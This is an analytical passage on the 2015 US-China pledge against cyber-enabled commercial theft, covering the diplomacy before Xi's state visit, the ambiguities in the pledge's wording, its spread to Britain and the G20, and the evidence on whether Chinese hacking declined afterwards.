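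James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China "the leading suspect" in the OPM hack (Akin Gump, *OPM and Where The Lines Are*). But the administration avoided naming China, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in *U.S. decides against publicly blaming China for OPM hack* (Dissent, 2015). Protesting would also have been awkward. "We can hardly go ballistic if we are doing the same thing," Goldsmith wrote in Lawfare, an online publication about national security law.

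This restraint risked encouraging more intrusions. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, complained that governments could now spy on a much larger scale than during the Cold War and with fewer consequences. Countries had at least arrested and expelled spies in Cold War cases, he said in SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*. Clapper himself warned that the intrusions would become bolder without deterrence, according to The Washington Times (2015).

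The administration was considering covert action in response to the breach, and it kept the planned sanctions on companies separate. But anger over the breach probably made it easier to punish the theft of trade secrets. According to the Washington Post, some officials had argued that sanctions over trade secrets would cause needless friction with China, and the severity of the breach helped change their minds.

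### The last four weeks

On 30 August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from stolen trade secrets. The sanctions would be the first use of the April order. Officials had not made a final decision but expected one soon, perhaps within two weeks. One official said the companies would be large multinationals. Officials expected to target about five companies, according to *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015).

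Xi was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit. Sanctions just before it would have humiliated him and possibly wrecked the visit. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Eyes China, Russia Sanctions Over Cyber Attacks* (2015) quoted officials as saying that sanctions before the trip were "possible but unlikely". But one official told the Post that the White House might shift the date by a few days, but he could not imagine it changing the overall decision. Others told Carrier Management (2015) that the theft had increased despite repeated diplomatic warnings, and that they saw no alternative to considering sanctions.

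Some people doubted that sanctions were wise. Jeffrey Bader, formerly Obama's main adviser on Asia, thought China was likely to retaliate, although he considered sanctions fair where the evidence against a company was clear. Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, doubted that sanctions would happen at all and predicted token ones at most. He argued that years of leaks about undecided officials were doing damage, because a country cannot deter anyone when the whole world can see that it has not made up its mind.

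China apparently took the threat more seriously than he did. In the second week of September it sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington. Meng led the Communist Party commission in charge of the police and courts. Reuters' *U.S., Chinese officials meet on cyber security issues* (2015) reported that his delegation held four days of talks, ending on Saturday 12 September. Meng visited James Comey at FBI headquarters and saw Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, at the White House.

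The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* gives little detail of what they said. It describes Rice's conversation with Meng as a "frank and open exchange", which in diplomatic language usually means that they disagreed. It also shows that the delegation met officials from the Treasury, which was the lead agency for the sanctions, and the Justice Department, which had been collecting the evidence for them. Meng's colleagues almost certainly understood from this that the threat of sanctions was serious.

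On 15 September a person familiar with White House thinking said that there would be no sanctions before Xi's visit (NDTV, *Obama warns China on cyber spying ahead of Xi visit*). The next day Obama told a meeting of chief executives that the theft was "an act of aggression that has to stop". He said he was preparing measures to show the Chinese that "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset" (Davis, *Obama Hints at Sanctions Against China Over Cyberattacks*, 2015). He also mentioned American skill at cyber warfare and said that if the United States went on the offensive, "a whole bunch of countries would have significant problems" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Weighing Sanctions Against China for Hacking*, 2015).

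Together, the leak and the warning gave Xi a reason to settle. He could have his state visit without sanctions, but if he offered nothing during it, he risked sanctions soon afterwards. Washington would have lost this leverage by cancelling the sanctions, or by imposing them in August before Xi could make an offer to avoid them.

It was not obvious that Xi would offer anything. Ruan Zongze, a former Chinese diplomat at a think tank linked to the foreign ministry, had recently told the Post that it was "impossible" to separate economic from political espionage in cyberspace. On 21 September Rice said that the two sides' differences would not be "papered over". *Obama to Press Chinese President Xi Jinping on Cyberattacks, Human Rights* (Paletta, 2015) reported that it was still unclear whether they could reach an agreement. Xi landed on the west coast on 22 September. In Seattle he condemned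 commercial theft and the hacking of government networks in the same sentence, as if they were equally criminal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015). On 25 September he and Obama announced the pledge, which covered only commercial theft.

### Why it took until 2015

The administration had been considering most of these measures for years, so no single event explains the change. *US ready to strike back against China cyberattacks* (Baldor, 2013) reported that officials were already looking at fines and trade penalties in the week that Mandiant exposed APT1. Goldsmith cites a press report from about the beginning of 2012 that listed trade sanctions, diplomatic pressure and indictments of Chinese nationals among the options. The April 2015 order had taken two years to prepare.

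In those years, officials gained a way to respond that did less harm to US interests. The United States lost a working group and some diplomatic goodwill when it charged five officers. Sanctions on about five companies would have done more harm, especially if China retaliated, but far less than a general trade fight. Officials therefore needed less provocation to act.

This explains why the United States could act by 2015, but not why it threatened to do so that September. The personnel-office breach had weakened the opposition inside the government, and Xi's visit set a date by which both sides wanted an answer. Without the visit, the decision might easily have been delayed again, as Goldsmith expected. He was right that the administration would hesitate to use sanctions. It had still not used the April order by the end of June 2016 (Martin and Inserra, 2016, *Obama’s Cyber Executive Order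 Remains Unused*).

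## What exactly did the two presidents promise?

The pledge is one 40-word sentence in a White House fact sheet that also covers Afghanistan, the ivory trade and a year of tourism. Obama and Xi paraphrased it differently at a press conference that afternoon. Both governments also made promises about police cooperation, regular meetings and international rules.

### The wording

Under the pledge, "neither country's government will conduct" the theft. A government conducts a theft when its own employees carry it out, as the officers of Unit 61398 allegedly did. Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, a commentary on the summit, raises the possibility that Xi does not count the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or the Ministry of State Security (MSS) as part of the "Chinese government", in which case his promise would not cover them. This reading has some basis for the PLA, which formally belongs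 to the Communist Party. But the White House lists the MSS, though not the PLA, among the Chinese bodies due to join the follow-up talks, which makes it hard for China to claim that the MSS is not part of its government. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) mentions a more ordinary worry, that the pledge might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

The words "knowingly support" extend the promise to hackers outside the government. Neither government defined support, which could mean paying hackers, giving them tools or protecting them from the police. "Knowingly" requires the government to be aware of what it is supporting. In the Chinese text published by the state news agency Xinhua (2015), the pledge has a phrase meaning roughly "while aware of the facts", while a similar passage elsewhere has a word closer to "intentionally". The difference could matter if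 a ministry knows that a contractor steals trade secrets on the side but keeps paying it for other work. The ministry would be aware of the theft but might not intend to support it.

The pledge covers only "cyber-enabled theft", meaning hacking. It applies to any intellectual property, "including trade secrets or other confidential business information", so price lists and emails count as well as designs. Bribing an engineer for the same designs would not break the pledge, nor would buying the company that owns them. Brookings suggested that China might switch to human spies or takeovers, but thought a switch to human spies would still help American companies because spies are easier to catch than hackers.

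A second promise partly fills this gap. In a White House fact sheet on economic relations issued the same day, both countries affirmed that states "should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation" of intellectual property to give their companies an advantage. This covers bribery as well as hacking, but it states a principle rather than saying, as the first pledge does, what the two governments "will" do. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same wording. Neither text defines theft or misappropriation, so in 2026 it was still open to argument whether training on the outputs of another company's AI counts.

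The last part of the pledge limits it to theft with the "intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The test is the government's motive rather than its target, so a government may still hack a company for security reasons. That test is hard to enforce because victims rarely learn who ends up using their files. Purposes can also change. Suppose an air force steals an engine design for its fighters, and three years later an official gives it to a maker of airliner engines. The Americans would presumably call that a violation, but China could reply that nobody had a commercial purpose at the time of the theft.

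At the press conference, Obama kept the condition about purpose, saying that neither government would steal "for commercial advantage". Xi left it out. In the official transcript, he says through an interpreter that the governments will not engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, that would also forbid stealing a fighter design for the air force. He was probably abbreviating, since the Chinese text includes the condition. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 29 September, Clapper said he did not believe the two countries had agreed "to stop spying on each other".

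The pledge is less clear about whose secrets it protects. According to Brookings, it does not cover companies in Europe, Asia or Africa, but its wording does not mention the victim's nationality. At the Senate hearing, Jeff Sessions described a company from an allied country whose bid for a contract the Chinese had obtained. Admiral Michael Rogers, who led the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, replied that such things had been happening and that the agreement reflected American concern about them. Read literally, the pledge protects a German firm as much as an American one, but Germany could not use the agreement to complain because it was not a party to it.

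### Requests for help, meetings and a hotline

The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with "malicious cyber activities". If the United States traced an intrusion to a server in Shanghai, it could ask China to investigate, collect electronic evidence and stop the activity. China would then report the results. China could ask the same of the United States. But each side would cooperate only as far as its own laws allowed, and would give updates only "as appropriate", which left plenty of room to refuse.

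To keep these requests from stalling, the presidents set up a ministerial dialogue that would first meet before the end of 2015 and then twice a year. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. China would send a minister-level official and representatives of the MSS and the police, justice and internet authorities. A hotline would let officials escalate disputes over requests.

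In *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, Lynch and Johnson, the two American leaders of the dialogue, call it a means of "ensuring that these commitments are upheld". That goes further than the fact sheet, which only has the dialogue review the "timeliness and quality" of responses to requests. China could answer every request promptly and still be stealing trade secrets the Americans had not noticed. But Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, told the senators that the meetings would at least give American officials a regular chance to say that China was not keeping its word.

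The remaining commitment was about international norms, or shared expectations of how states should behave. Both countries welcomed a July 2015 report by UN experts and promised to set up their own senior group to discuss norms. Obama said he wanted rules that were "enforceable and clear". Brookings pointed out that the two countries had not agreed to implement the UN report's findings on critical infrastructure.

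### What they left out

The pledge has no legal force, so a company whose designs were stolen could not sue either government for breaking it. The two countries signed a memorandum on development aid during the same visit, but the White House mentions no signature on the pledge. Obama called it a "common understanding". Work told the senators that it "isn't a treaty or anything like that" and described it as a confidence-building measure, a step that lets rivals test whether they can trust each other.

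The agreement also sets no penalties. When Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, asked what would happen if one side broke it, Clapper said he knew of no specific penalty but that there were "implied penalties". He meant sanctions, and the threat of them had brought Meng to Washington. Obama said he had told Xi that he would use sanctions and other tools against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", so the pledge did not excuse past thefts. Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015), in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, drew the same conclusion about Chinese companies that had already profited from stolen secrets. When a reporter asked Xi whether he would prosecute Chinese hackers and whether he would answer American sanctions with his own, he addressed neither point directly but said that the two sides should not "politicize this issue".

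The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whatever the victims noticed. Obama said that the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that his government would be watching. Clapper said his agencies were in "trust but verify" mode. When John McCain, the committee's chairman, asked him whether he was optimistic, Clapper said no.

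Even if American agencies caught China breaking the pledge, they might not be able to prove it in public. Kohne and colleagues expected the government to keep some of its evidence secret to protect its sources. Brookings predicted that reporters would keep asking private security firms whether the Chinese were still hacking, while the administration said little.

China did not admit to doing anything wrong. Shortly before the summit, Xi told the Wall Street Journal in writing that his government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form" or encourage companies to do so, according to Brookings. At the press conference he said that China "strongly opposes and combats" such theft. Obama said that the United States did not do it either.

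China's denials may have made the agreement possible, because Xi could order the hacking to stop without conceding that he or his army had ever been responsible. Kohne and colleagues still thought the pledge was significant, because China had now acknowledged that this kind of hacking was wrong. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of outcomes includes a promise that companies from both countries will work together to start up a reactor at Sanmen, one of the Westinghouse projects in China, but it does not mention the stolen pipe designs.

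### Four cases

Suppose Chinese army hackers break into an American steelmaker and copy its confidential plans for a trade case against Chinese imports. If they pass the plans to Chinese steel companies, which can then prepare their defence and adjust their prices, the pledge clearly forbids it. The case is less clear if the plans go no further than the trade ministry. China would have an argument that its officials only wanted to prepare for a dispute between governments, which is a normal reason to spy. But the ministry would be preparing to defend Chinese steelmakers' sales, so the purpose still looks mainly commercial, and the case falls inside the pledge.

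The pledge does not cover personnel records, like those that hackers took from the Office of Personnel Management. Mazie Hirono, a Democratic senator, asked Clapper whether that breach counted as espionage, and he said yes. The pledge therefore permits a theft that harmed millions of people, even though it forbids stealing one solar company's price list. The United States could still ask China to help investigate such a breach, since Lynch and Johnson say that the promise to share information between police forces extends to "breaches of sensitive information".

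Aerospace data with both military and civilian uses is the hardest case. Manchin complained that China's J-20 and J-31 fighters closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35, and Work agreed that stolen information had helped China develop its weapons. If the Chinese air force steals a wing design for a fighter, that is security espionage. But the state-owned companies that build China's fighters also want to sell civilian aircraft parts. One of them, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, signed an agreement with Boeing on parts for the 747-8 during Xi's visit, according to the foreign ministry's list. A wing design stolen for a fighter might help the same company win civilian orders.

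The pledge does not specify whether a commercial purpose has to be the only one, the main one or one of several. Su Bin's hackers had both commercial and military purposes, since they expected the aircraft data to help his company as well as the armed forces. Clapper seemed to take a broad view. He told the senators that the agreement covered theft to give an advantage to Chinese commercial firms "or their defense industries". The words "companies or commercial sectors" can be read that way if a state-owned arms maker counts as a company. But that reading would forbid much of the weapons espionage that the United States elsewhere treats as normal, and it is hard to believe that China had agreed to that. Whether the pledge covers such mixed cases will stay in doubt until the two governments define the line. Burke notes that neither president explained where he thought it lay.

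The fourth case is a contractor who hacks an American company without orders and then looks for a buyer. The government did not conduct this theft, but it may have knowingly supported it, depending on what officials knew and did. A ministry that regularly buys stolen designs for state-owned companies clearly supports the theft, because the contractor steals expecting it to pay. If nobody in the government has heard of him, there is no violation. The case is less clear if officials suspect what he is doing and leave him alone.

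Xi raised this problem himself. According to Obama, he said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this, but he expected both governments not to sponsor such hackers and to cooperate against any they discovered. Work said China had sometimes answered American complaints by blaming a hacker it did not control. Under the new agreement, the United States could reply by asking China to prosecute him or hand over the evidence, and Chinese officials could no longer claim they did not know about him.

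McCain rejected this. He told Work that American investigators had already identified the PLA building that the attacks came from, and that it was "very disingenuous" to suggest that nobody knew who was responsible. He was right about Unit 61398, but responsibility is harder to establish in cases involving freelancers.

### Can the two kinds of espionage be separated?

The United States maintained that it spied on foreign companies, but not to benefit American ones. According to Brookings, American agencies collect economic intelligence abroad to understand other countries' finances and to uncover bribery and corruption that hurt American business, but they do not pass it to American companies to help them compete. Brookings suggested that the administration might expect China to follow the same rule.

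China objected to this separation. Ruan, the former diplomat, had called it impossible, and Chinese officials could point to press reports on the documents that Snowden leaked. The reports described NSA spying on Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. To a Chinese official, this looked like what the Americans were complaining about. The Americans answered that the agency spied for security and foreign-policy reasons. The reports did not show that it had given either company's secrets to American competitors, so they do not show that it did what the pledge forbids. But outsiders had to take Washington's word about how it used the information, just as the Americans were being asked to take Beijing's.

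The American rule also allows companies to benefit indirectly. For example, American spies might learn that a European firm has bribed a minister to win a contract, and American diplomats might protest until the minister reopens the bidding. An American company could then win the contract without ever seeing the intelligence. Most people would find this less objectionable than stealing the European firm's designs, because the spies exposed a crime and took nothing a competitor could use.

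The distinction also suits the United States better than China. American companies led in many industries, so they had more to lose from theft and less to gain. Most of them are private, and a US agency that stole a foreign design would have to choose which competitor to give it to. China was trying to catch up, and its government owned many of the companies that could use stolen technology. Chinese leaders could therefore treat helping those companies as both economic policy and national security.

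These are good reasons to doubt that there is a clear line between commercial and national-security spying, but they do not excuse every theft. SolarWorld's cash-flow figures, for example, had no obvious use to China's armed forces. The disagreement matters most for technologies like aircraft engines and semiconductors, which are also among the most valuable things to steal. Under Donald Trump, Burke writes, the United States began to treat economic security and national security as much the same thing, which gave China another argument for treating commercial secrets as security targets.

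Clapper came close to conceding part of the Chinese case at the Senate hearing. He said that the United States practises cyber-espionage too, "but we're not bad at it", and that people who live in glass houses should think before they throw rocks. McCain asked whether that made it acceptable for China to steal the plans for American fighter jets, and called the idea "astounding". Clapper replied that he had not said it was a good thing, only that both nations did it. His caution made sense for fighter plans, since the United States would not want to accept a rule against stealing military secrets. That reason applies less to price lists and bids, which the American government said it did not steal for its companies.

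### How the promise spread

Britain was the first country to follow the United States. On 22 October 2015, during Xi's visit to London, Britain and China agreed not to "conduct or support" the same kind of theft, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015). They also set up a high-level security dialogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK and China Shake Hands on Cyber IP-Theft Deal* found no sign that the promise had any legal force.

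G20 leaders met in Antalya on 15 and 16 November. According to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, Obama said afterwards that the United States had drafted the norms they adopted. The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) presents the norms as building on his agreement with Xi. In the communiqué, the G20 (2015) also affirmed that international law applies to states' conduct online, and called on states to respect freedom from "unlawful and arbitrary interference of privacy". That last principle is hard to reconcile with mass surveillance by any government, including the American one.

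The wording changed a little each time.

| Agreement | Strength | Support for hackers | Who should not benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, September 2015 | Governments "will" not | "Knowingly support" | "Companies or commercial sectors" |
| UK–China, October 2015 | Countries "agree not to" | "Support" | Not specified |
| G20, November 2015 | "No country should" | "Support" | "Companies or commercial sectors" |
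| UK–China, June 2016 | Countries "agree" not to | "Support" | Not specified |

Britain and the G20 dropped the word "knowingly", which could make the promise stricter because a government might break it by unknowingly helping thieves. But all four agreements still require an intent to provide an advantage. If that means the government's own intent, the omission changes almost nothing, since a government can hardly intend to help its companies through a theft it does not know about.

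The G20 version applied to many more countries, which Burke thinks gave it a legitimacy that a smaller group of like-minded states could not have provided. He also argues that the United States had to win over China first. By some estimates China was behind more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a norm without it would have missed the main problem. But the G20 leaders did not create a hotline, a procedure for requests or regular meetings to discuss violations, so members had no set channel for complaints.

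In the UK government's *China-UK High Level Security Dialogue* (2016), published after the first meeting that June, Britain and China repeated their earlier promise and added commitments to answer requests for help promptly, create a way to take problems to more senior officials, and monitor progress regularly. Australia and Canada, also American allies, announced similar agreements with China in 2017. None of these agreements settled what counts as a commercial purpose when a stolen design also has military uses.

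## Did the hacking fall, and was the pledge the reason?

Chinese hacking of American organisations fell sharply in the years around the pledge, as far as security firms could see, but most of the fall came before Obama and Xi met. The main evidence is a FireEye study published in June 2016, nine months after the summit. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a drop of 90 per cent over two years.

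### How many intruders FireEye saw

FireEye searched its records from early 2013 to mid-2016 for the work of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 network compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries, most often Britain and Japan. One victim was a Chinese conglomerate.

FireEye then plotted the number of active compromises in each month. The number peaked at just over 70 in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), and began a lasting decline in mid-2014. FireEye published only the graph, without the underlying numbers. In his master's thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017), US Navy lieutenant Chua estimated from the graph that there were about 35 active compromises in December 2014, 15 in August 2015, 10 in September 2015 and 3 in May 2016.

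The monthly figures add up to far more than 262 because a break-in that lasts eight months counts in all eight. The graph therefore shows how many break-ins were under way each month, not how many began, although press reports often treated it as a count of attacks. The figures would fall if hackers broke in less often or if victims threw them out sooner.

The median time from break-in to discovery fell from 205 days in 2014 to 146 in 2015, according to Mandiant case records reported by SecurityWeek. If intrusions became 29 per cent shorter and nothing else changed, the number active at any one time would fall by roughly 29 per cent, so most of the decline still needs another explanation.

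The numbers dropped again in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that the Chinese side might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity during the summit, but noted that the numbers were already falling.

The hacking did not stop after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them planted a backdoor at an American aerospace company in September or October 2015, mapped the network and collected passwords. Another left a backdoor at an American healthcare organisation in March 2016. A third got into a European consulting company and prepared to send out files on technology used in American military projects. In most of these cases, FireEye saw the intruders establish access but did not see them take files.

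FireEye's staff gave different explanations for these intrusions. Laura Galante told Reuters that two American firms hacked in 2016 both had government contracts, so the hackers may have been looking for a route to military or government secrets, which the pledge allows. But her colleague Mike Oppenheim said hackers in semiconductor makers' networks wanted intellectual property, according to CyberScoop's *Experts*.

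### What the count can bear

FireEye could count only the break-ins it learned of through its investigations, its monitoring of clients' networks, and alerts from its equipment. According to CyberScoop, most of the data came from companies rather than governments, and it covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. If a group switched from attacking a FireEye customer to attacking a company that used another security firm, it would disappear from the graph.

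FireEye, at least, had no commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the decline.

The count is a poor measure of damage because the theft of a password list and the theft of several terabytes of files each count as one compromise. It also mixes commercial cyber-espionage with security espionage, because FireEye often could not tell them apart. Testing the pledge properly would require a graph of commercial theft alone, and no security firm had the information to draw one.

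The last months on the graph are the least reliable, because victims discover intruders late. Suppose that 60 compromises are active at all times, so that nothing ever improves. Suppose also that in any period of 146 days, investigators discover half of the intruders who are still hidden. An analyst who drew the graph on 31 May 2016 would see a steep decline:

| End of month | Compromises really active | Of these, discovered by 31 May 2016 |
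|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 60 | 58 |
| May 2015 | 60 | 49 |
| September 2015 | 60 | 41 |
| December 2015 | 60 | 31 |
| March 2016 | 60 | 15 |
| April 2016 | 60 | 8 |

In the example, the analyst's line falls by 86 per cent even though the hackers have changed nothing. FireEye's very low figures for the spring of 2016 are therefore weak evidence of how much hacking took place. But late discovery cannot account for the earlier decline, because the example gives 41 for September 2015, while FireEye's graph showed about 10.

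A longer delay does not change this much. SC Media's *Companies quicker to detect breaches, hackers more aggressive* reports that breaches take about 320 days to come to light when outsiders discover them, and 56 days when companies find them themselves. With a delay of 320 days, the example still gives 25 for September 2015. The typical delay in FireEye's data was probably shorter than 146 days. A Mandiant vice president said in CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier* that the 146-day statistic leaves out breaches that companies shut down within days, and that Mandiant tracks its continuously monitored clients separately. FireEye's study included those clients.

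The decline in hacking before the pledge is well supported, but the decline after it, which matters most for judging the pledge, is much less certain.

### What others saw

Evidence from CrowdStrike, a rival security firm, seemed to show China breaking its pledge almost at once. Menn (2015), in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, reported on 19 October that CrowdStrike's software had blocked Chinese government hackers at five technology and two pharmaceutical companies. Addady (2015), in *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*, reported that CrowdStrike's timeline showed 11 attempts after the pledge. The first came on 26 September, before Xi had left the United States.

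This does not contradict FireEye, which counted successful break-ins, and it may not show a violation. emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) objected that nobody can tell what hackers would have done with data they never got. A government may break into a technology company to spy on its users or to find weaknesses in its products. Even drug companies can be security targets, since a leaked American cable from 2009 listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. The objection is sound, but if investigators cannot tell why hackers broke in, a fall in break-ins does not prove that China was keeping its promise either.

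Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, later changed his mind. In an October 2016 interview that Chua cites, Alperovitch called the change in China's behaviour "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years". Chua also cites the antivirus maker Symantec, which said in 2017 that its detections of Chinese espionage malware had dropped considerably since the agreement. So three competing firms agreed that the hacking had fallen.

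FBI figures cited by The Cipher Brief, a security news site, show by contrast a 53 per cent rise in economic espionage by hacking from 2014 to 2015, with 95 per cent of the incidents linked to the Chinese government. But most of 2015 came before the pledge, and the FBI's figures depend on when victims discover a theft and whether they report it. More companies may have reported thefts after the 2014 indictment, or discovered thefts from years earlier. FireEye's records also have gaps, but they date each intrusion to the months when it was active.

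American officials mostly said that China was hacking less but had not stopped. Admiral Rogers of the NSA testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined, and CIA director John Brennan said that summer that his colleagues were uncovering fewer attacks. Clapper told Congress the following January that China had not stopped hacking American businesses, according to a congressman quoted by SC Media. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, later said he thought China was violating the agreement, although the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). These statements are consistent, because the pledge allows no commercial theft, so China could steal much less and still violate it.

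The most authoritative official judgment is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018). It reported, without giving numbers, that intelligence agencies and private experts were still finding Chinese activity, but "at lower volumes than existed before" the pledge. Most of the operations they detected against private industry were aimed at defence contractors with security clearances, or at IT and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. Many of these firms look like security targets. The centre also defined economic espionage more broadly than the pledge does, as any theft of a trade secret, whoever benefits.

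### A statistical test

Chua's thesis appears to be the only study that uses incident data to test the pledge's effect. He fitted straight lines to values he read off FireEye's graph. The number of active compromises fell by about 1.5 a month before the pledge and about 0.5 a month after it.

The decline slowed in absolute terms, as it had to with so few compromises left, but Chua argues that it sped up in relative terms. The number of compromises fell by 57 per cent from December 2014 to August 2015 (from 35 to 15) and by 70 per cent from September 2015 to May 2016 (from 10 to 3). The monthly figures also became steadier, which he takes as a sign that Beijing had its hackers under control. He concludes that the pledge accelerated and stabilised a decline that had already begun.

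The numbers are too small to support this. If FireEye had missed two compromises in May 2016, the second fall would be 50 per cent rather than 70, and the apparent acceleration would disappear. It could easily have missed two because of late discovery. The steadiness also proves little, because a figure that averages five cannot swing by 20 as a figure of 60 can.

Chua also used a public log of attacks around the world, kept by the blog Hackmageddon. It recorded an average of 73 attacks a month in 2014, 85 in 2015 and 88.5 in 2016, so growth slowed after the pledge. But the log does not separate Chinese attacks from others, and he admits that the trend lines fit the data poorly. He also scored a set of incidents for severity. Severity was falling too, and again the fall had begun before the pledge.

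Chua had no comparison group. A better test would compare attacks by Chinese groups with attacks on the same companies by, for example, Russian groups. If both fell together, improved defences would be the likely cause.

### Eight explanations

People have proposed at least eight causes for the decline. These causes differ in when the decline should have started and what else should have happened at the same time.

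| Proposed cause | When the fall should start | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | After September 2015 | The army and the MSS both give up commercial theft but keep spying for security |
| The indictment | After May 2014 | The army cuts back most |
| The threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Theft for large Chinese companies falls |
| Army reorganisation | About the end of 2015, or somewhat earlier | Army hackers turn to military targets |
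| The anti-corruption drive | Gradually from 2013 | Officers stop hacking for private customers |
| Better concealment | When hackers change their methods | Old break-ins come to light years later |
| A handover to the MSS | When army hackers stop | Civilian hackers go after the same companies |
| A turn towards Russia and Asia | When American break-ins fall | Break-ins elsewhere rise |

The pledge came too late to start the decline, since the number of active compromises had already fallen to about 10 by September 2015. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the agreement because it "had already changed direction". If so, the decline helped cause the pledge. The pledge may still have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. China carried out other parts of the agreement. Chua notes that by early October 2015 it had arrested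 some hackers at America's request. The promised hotline was running by August 2016. However, arresting a few hackers is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up useful secrets.

The threat of sanctions could explain the dip in hacking in the summer of 2015. The dip seems to have begun before the Washington Post revealed the sanctions plans on 30 August, but China had known about the sanctions order since April. Xi's visit could explain the dip equally well, since Beijing had good reason to avoid a scandal in the weeks before he arrived.

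The indictment best fits the start of the decline. *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb* (Wittes, 2015) quotes a Washington Post report in which American officials said the PLA quietly began dismantling its apparatus for commercial theft in the months after the charges. According to the officials, PLA leaders reviewed their hacking operations with Xi's approval and cracked down on officers who hacked on the side and sold the results to companies. The MSS, meanwhile, continued to steal commercial secrets.

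The difference between the army and the MSS is important evidence that the indictment, rather than the pledge, restrained the army. A pledge by the whole government should have restrained both, but the indictment had named only army officers. Still, the officials may have wanted to credit their own indictment, and other events in those months may also have played a part. Xi had taken charge of a new committee on internet security in February 2014, and in June he set up an army research centre for cyber intelligence.

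### Was the army hacking without permission?

Xi began a campaign against corruption soon after he took power in late 2012, and the army was one of its main targets. Sixteen senior officers were under investigation in January 2015 for offenses that included selling ranks. If military hackers were doing some of the commercial hacking on the side for their own profit, this campaign would have reduced it whatever the Americans did.

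There are signs that some of the apparently commercial hacking was private work or a by-product of security espionage. According to the 2014 indictment, a state-owned company had "hired" the army's Unit 61398 to build its database, which sounds like a private arrangement. Greg Austin, who wrote a book on China's cyber policy, doubts that the army had an organised way to pass secrets to industry. He told MIT Technology Review that about 400 Chinese firms exported solar products, so it is unclear which of them would have received the files stolen from SolarWorld. He thinks that hackers used to take everything they could and sort it later. If so, hackers who wanted the design of a solar panel would have taken its price too, and a security espionage operation could look like a commercial one.

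His theory does not fit all the evidence. SolarWorld's hackers took legal documents about a trade case, which have nothing to do with panel design. The Strategist, an Australian defence policy website, describes another case from an American trade investigation. In 2012 a state-owned oil company asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas firms, to strengthen its position in negotiations. The Strategist regards such work as a regular service to the economy, because China officially defines state security to include economic security. Xi's campaign would explain a fall in private deals better than a fall in work like this.

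The army's reorganisation could explain both. On 31 December 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force, which brought most of the army's hackers together with its specialists in space and electronic warfare. Commanders who wanted these people to prepare for war had less reason to let them hack for companies. Early in 2016 Hao Yeli, a retired general who had helped to run the army's electronic warfare department, wrote that the new force needed a more "positive image" and should counter the presumption that it mostly stole intellectual property. The force was created too late to have started the decline, but it helps to explain why the army did not return to commercial theft.

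### Did the hackers hide, or go elsewhere?

Perhaps the hackers only became harder to detect. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, imagined Beijing telling them to steal what was worth stealing but to "do it in a way that's not so obvious". Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, on the role of skill: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING."

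Most of the hackers that investigators could still see had not become much stealthier after the pledge. FireEye's analysts told CyberScoop that the groups used the same malware, servers and working habits as before. One group did not change the tools it used on chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States between mid-2014 and June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools, but only after a public report had exposed one of them. Chua adds that APT3, which FireEye considered one of the more sophisticated groups, still relied on known flaws in ageing software in 2016.

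This evidence is limited because investigators can only study the hackers they catch. Finding many old break-ins later would be stronger evidence that hackers had hidden their activity. American indictments from 2017 and 2018 do describe some thefts that took place after the pledge. But in 2018 American intelligence agencies still put Chinese activity below its earlier level, so concealment probably explains only part of the decline.

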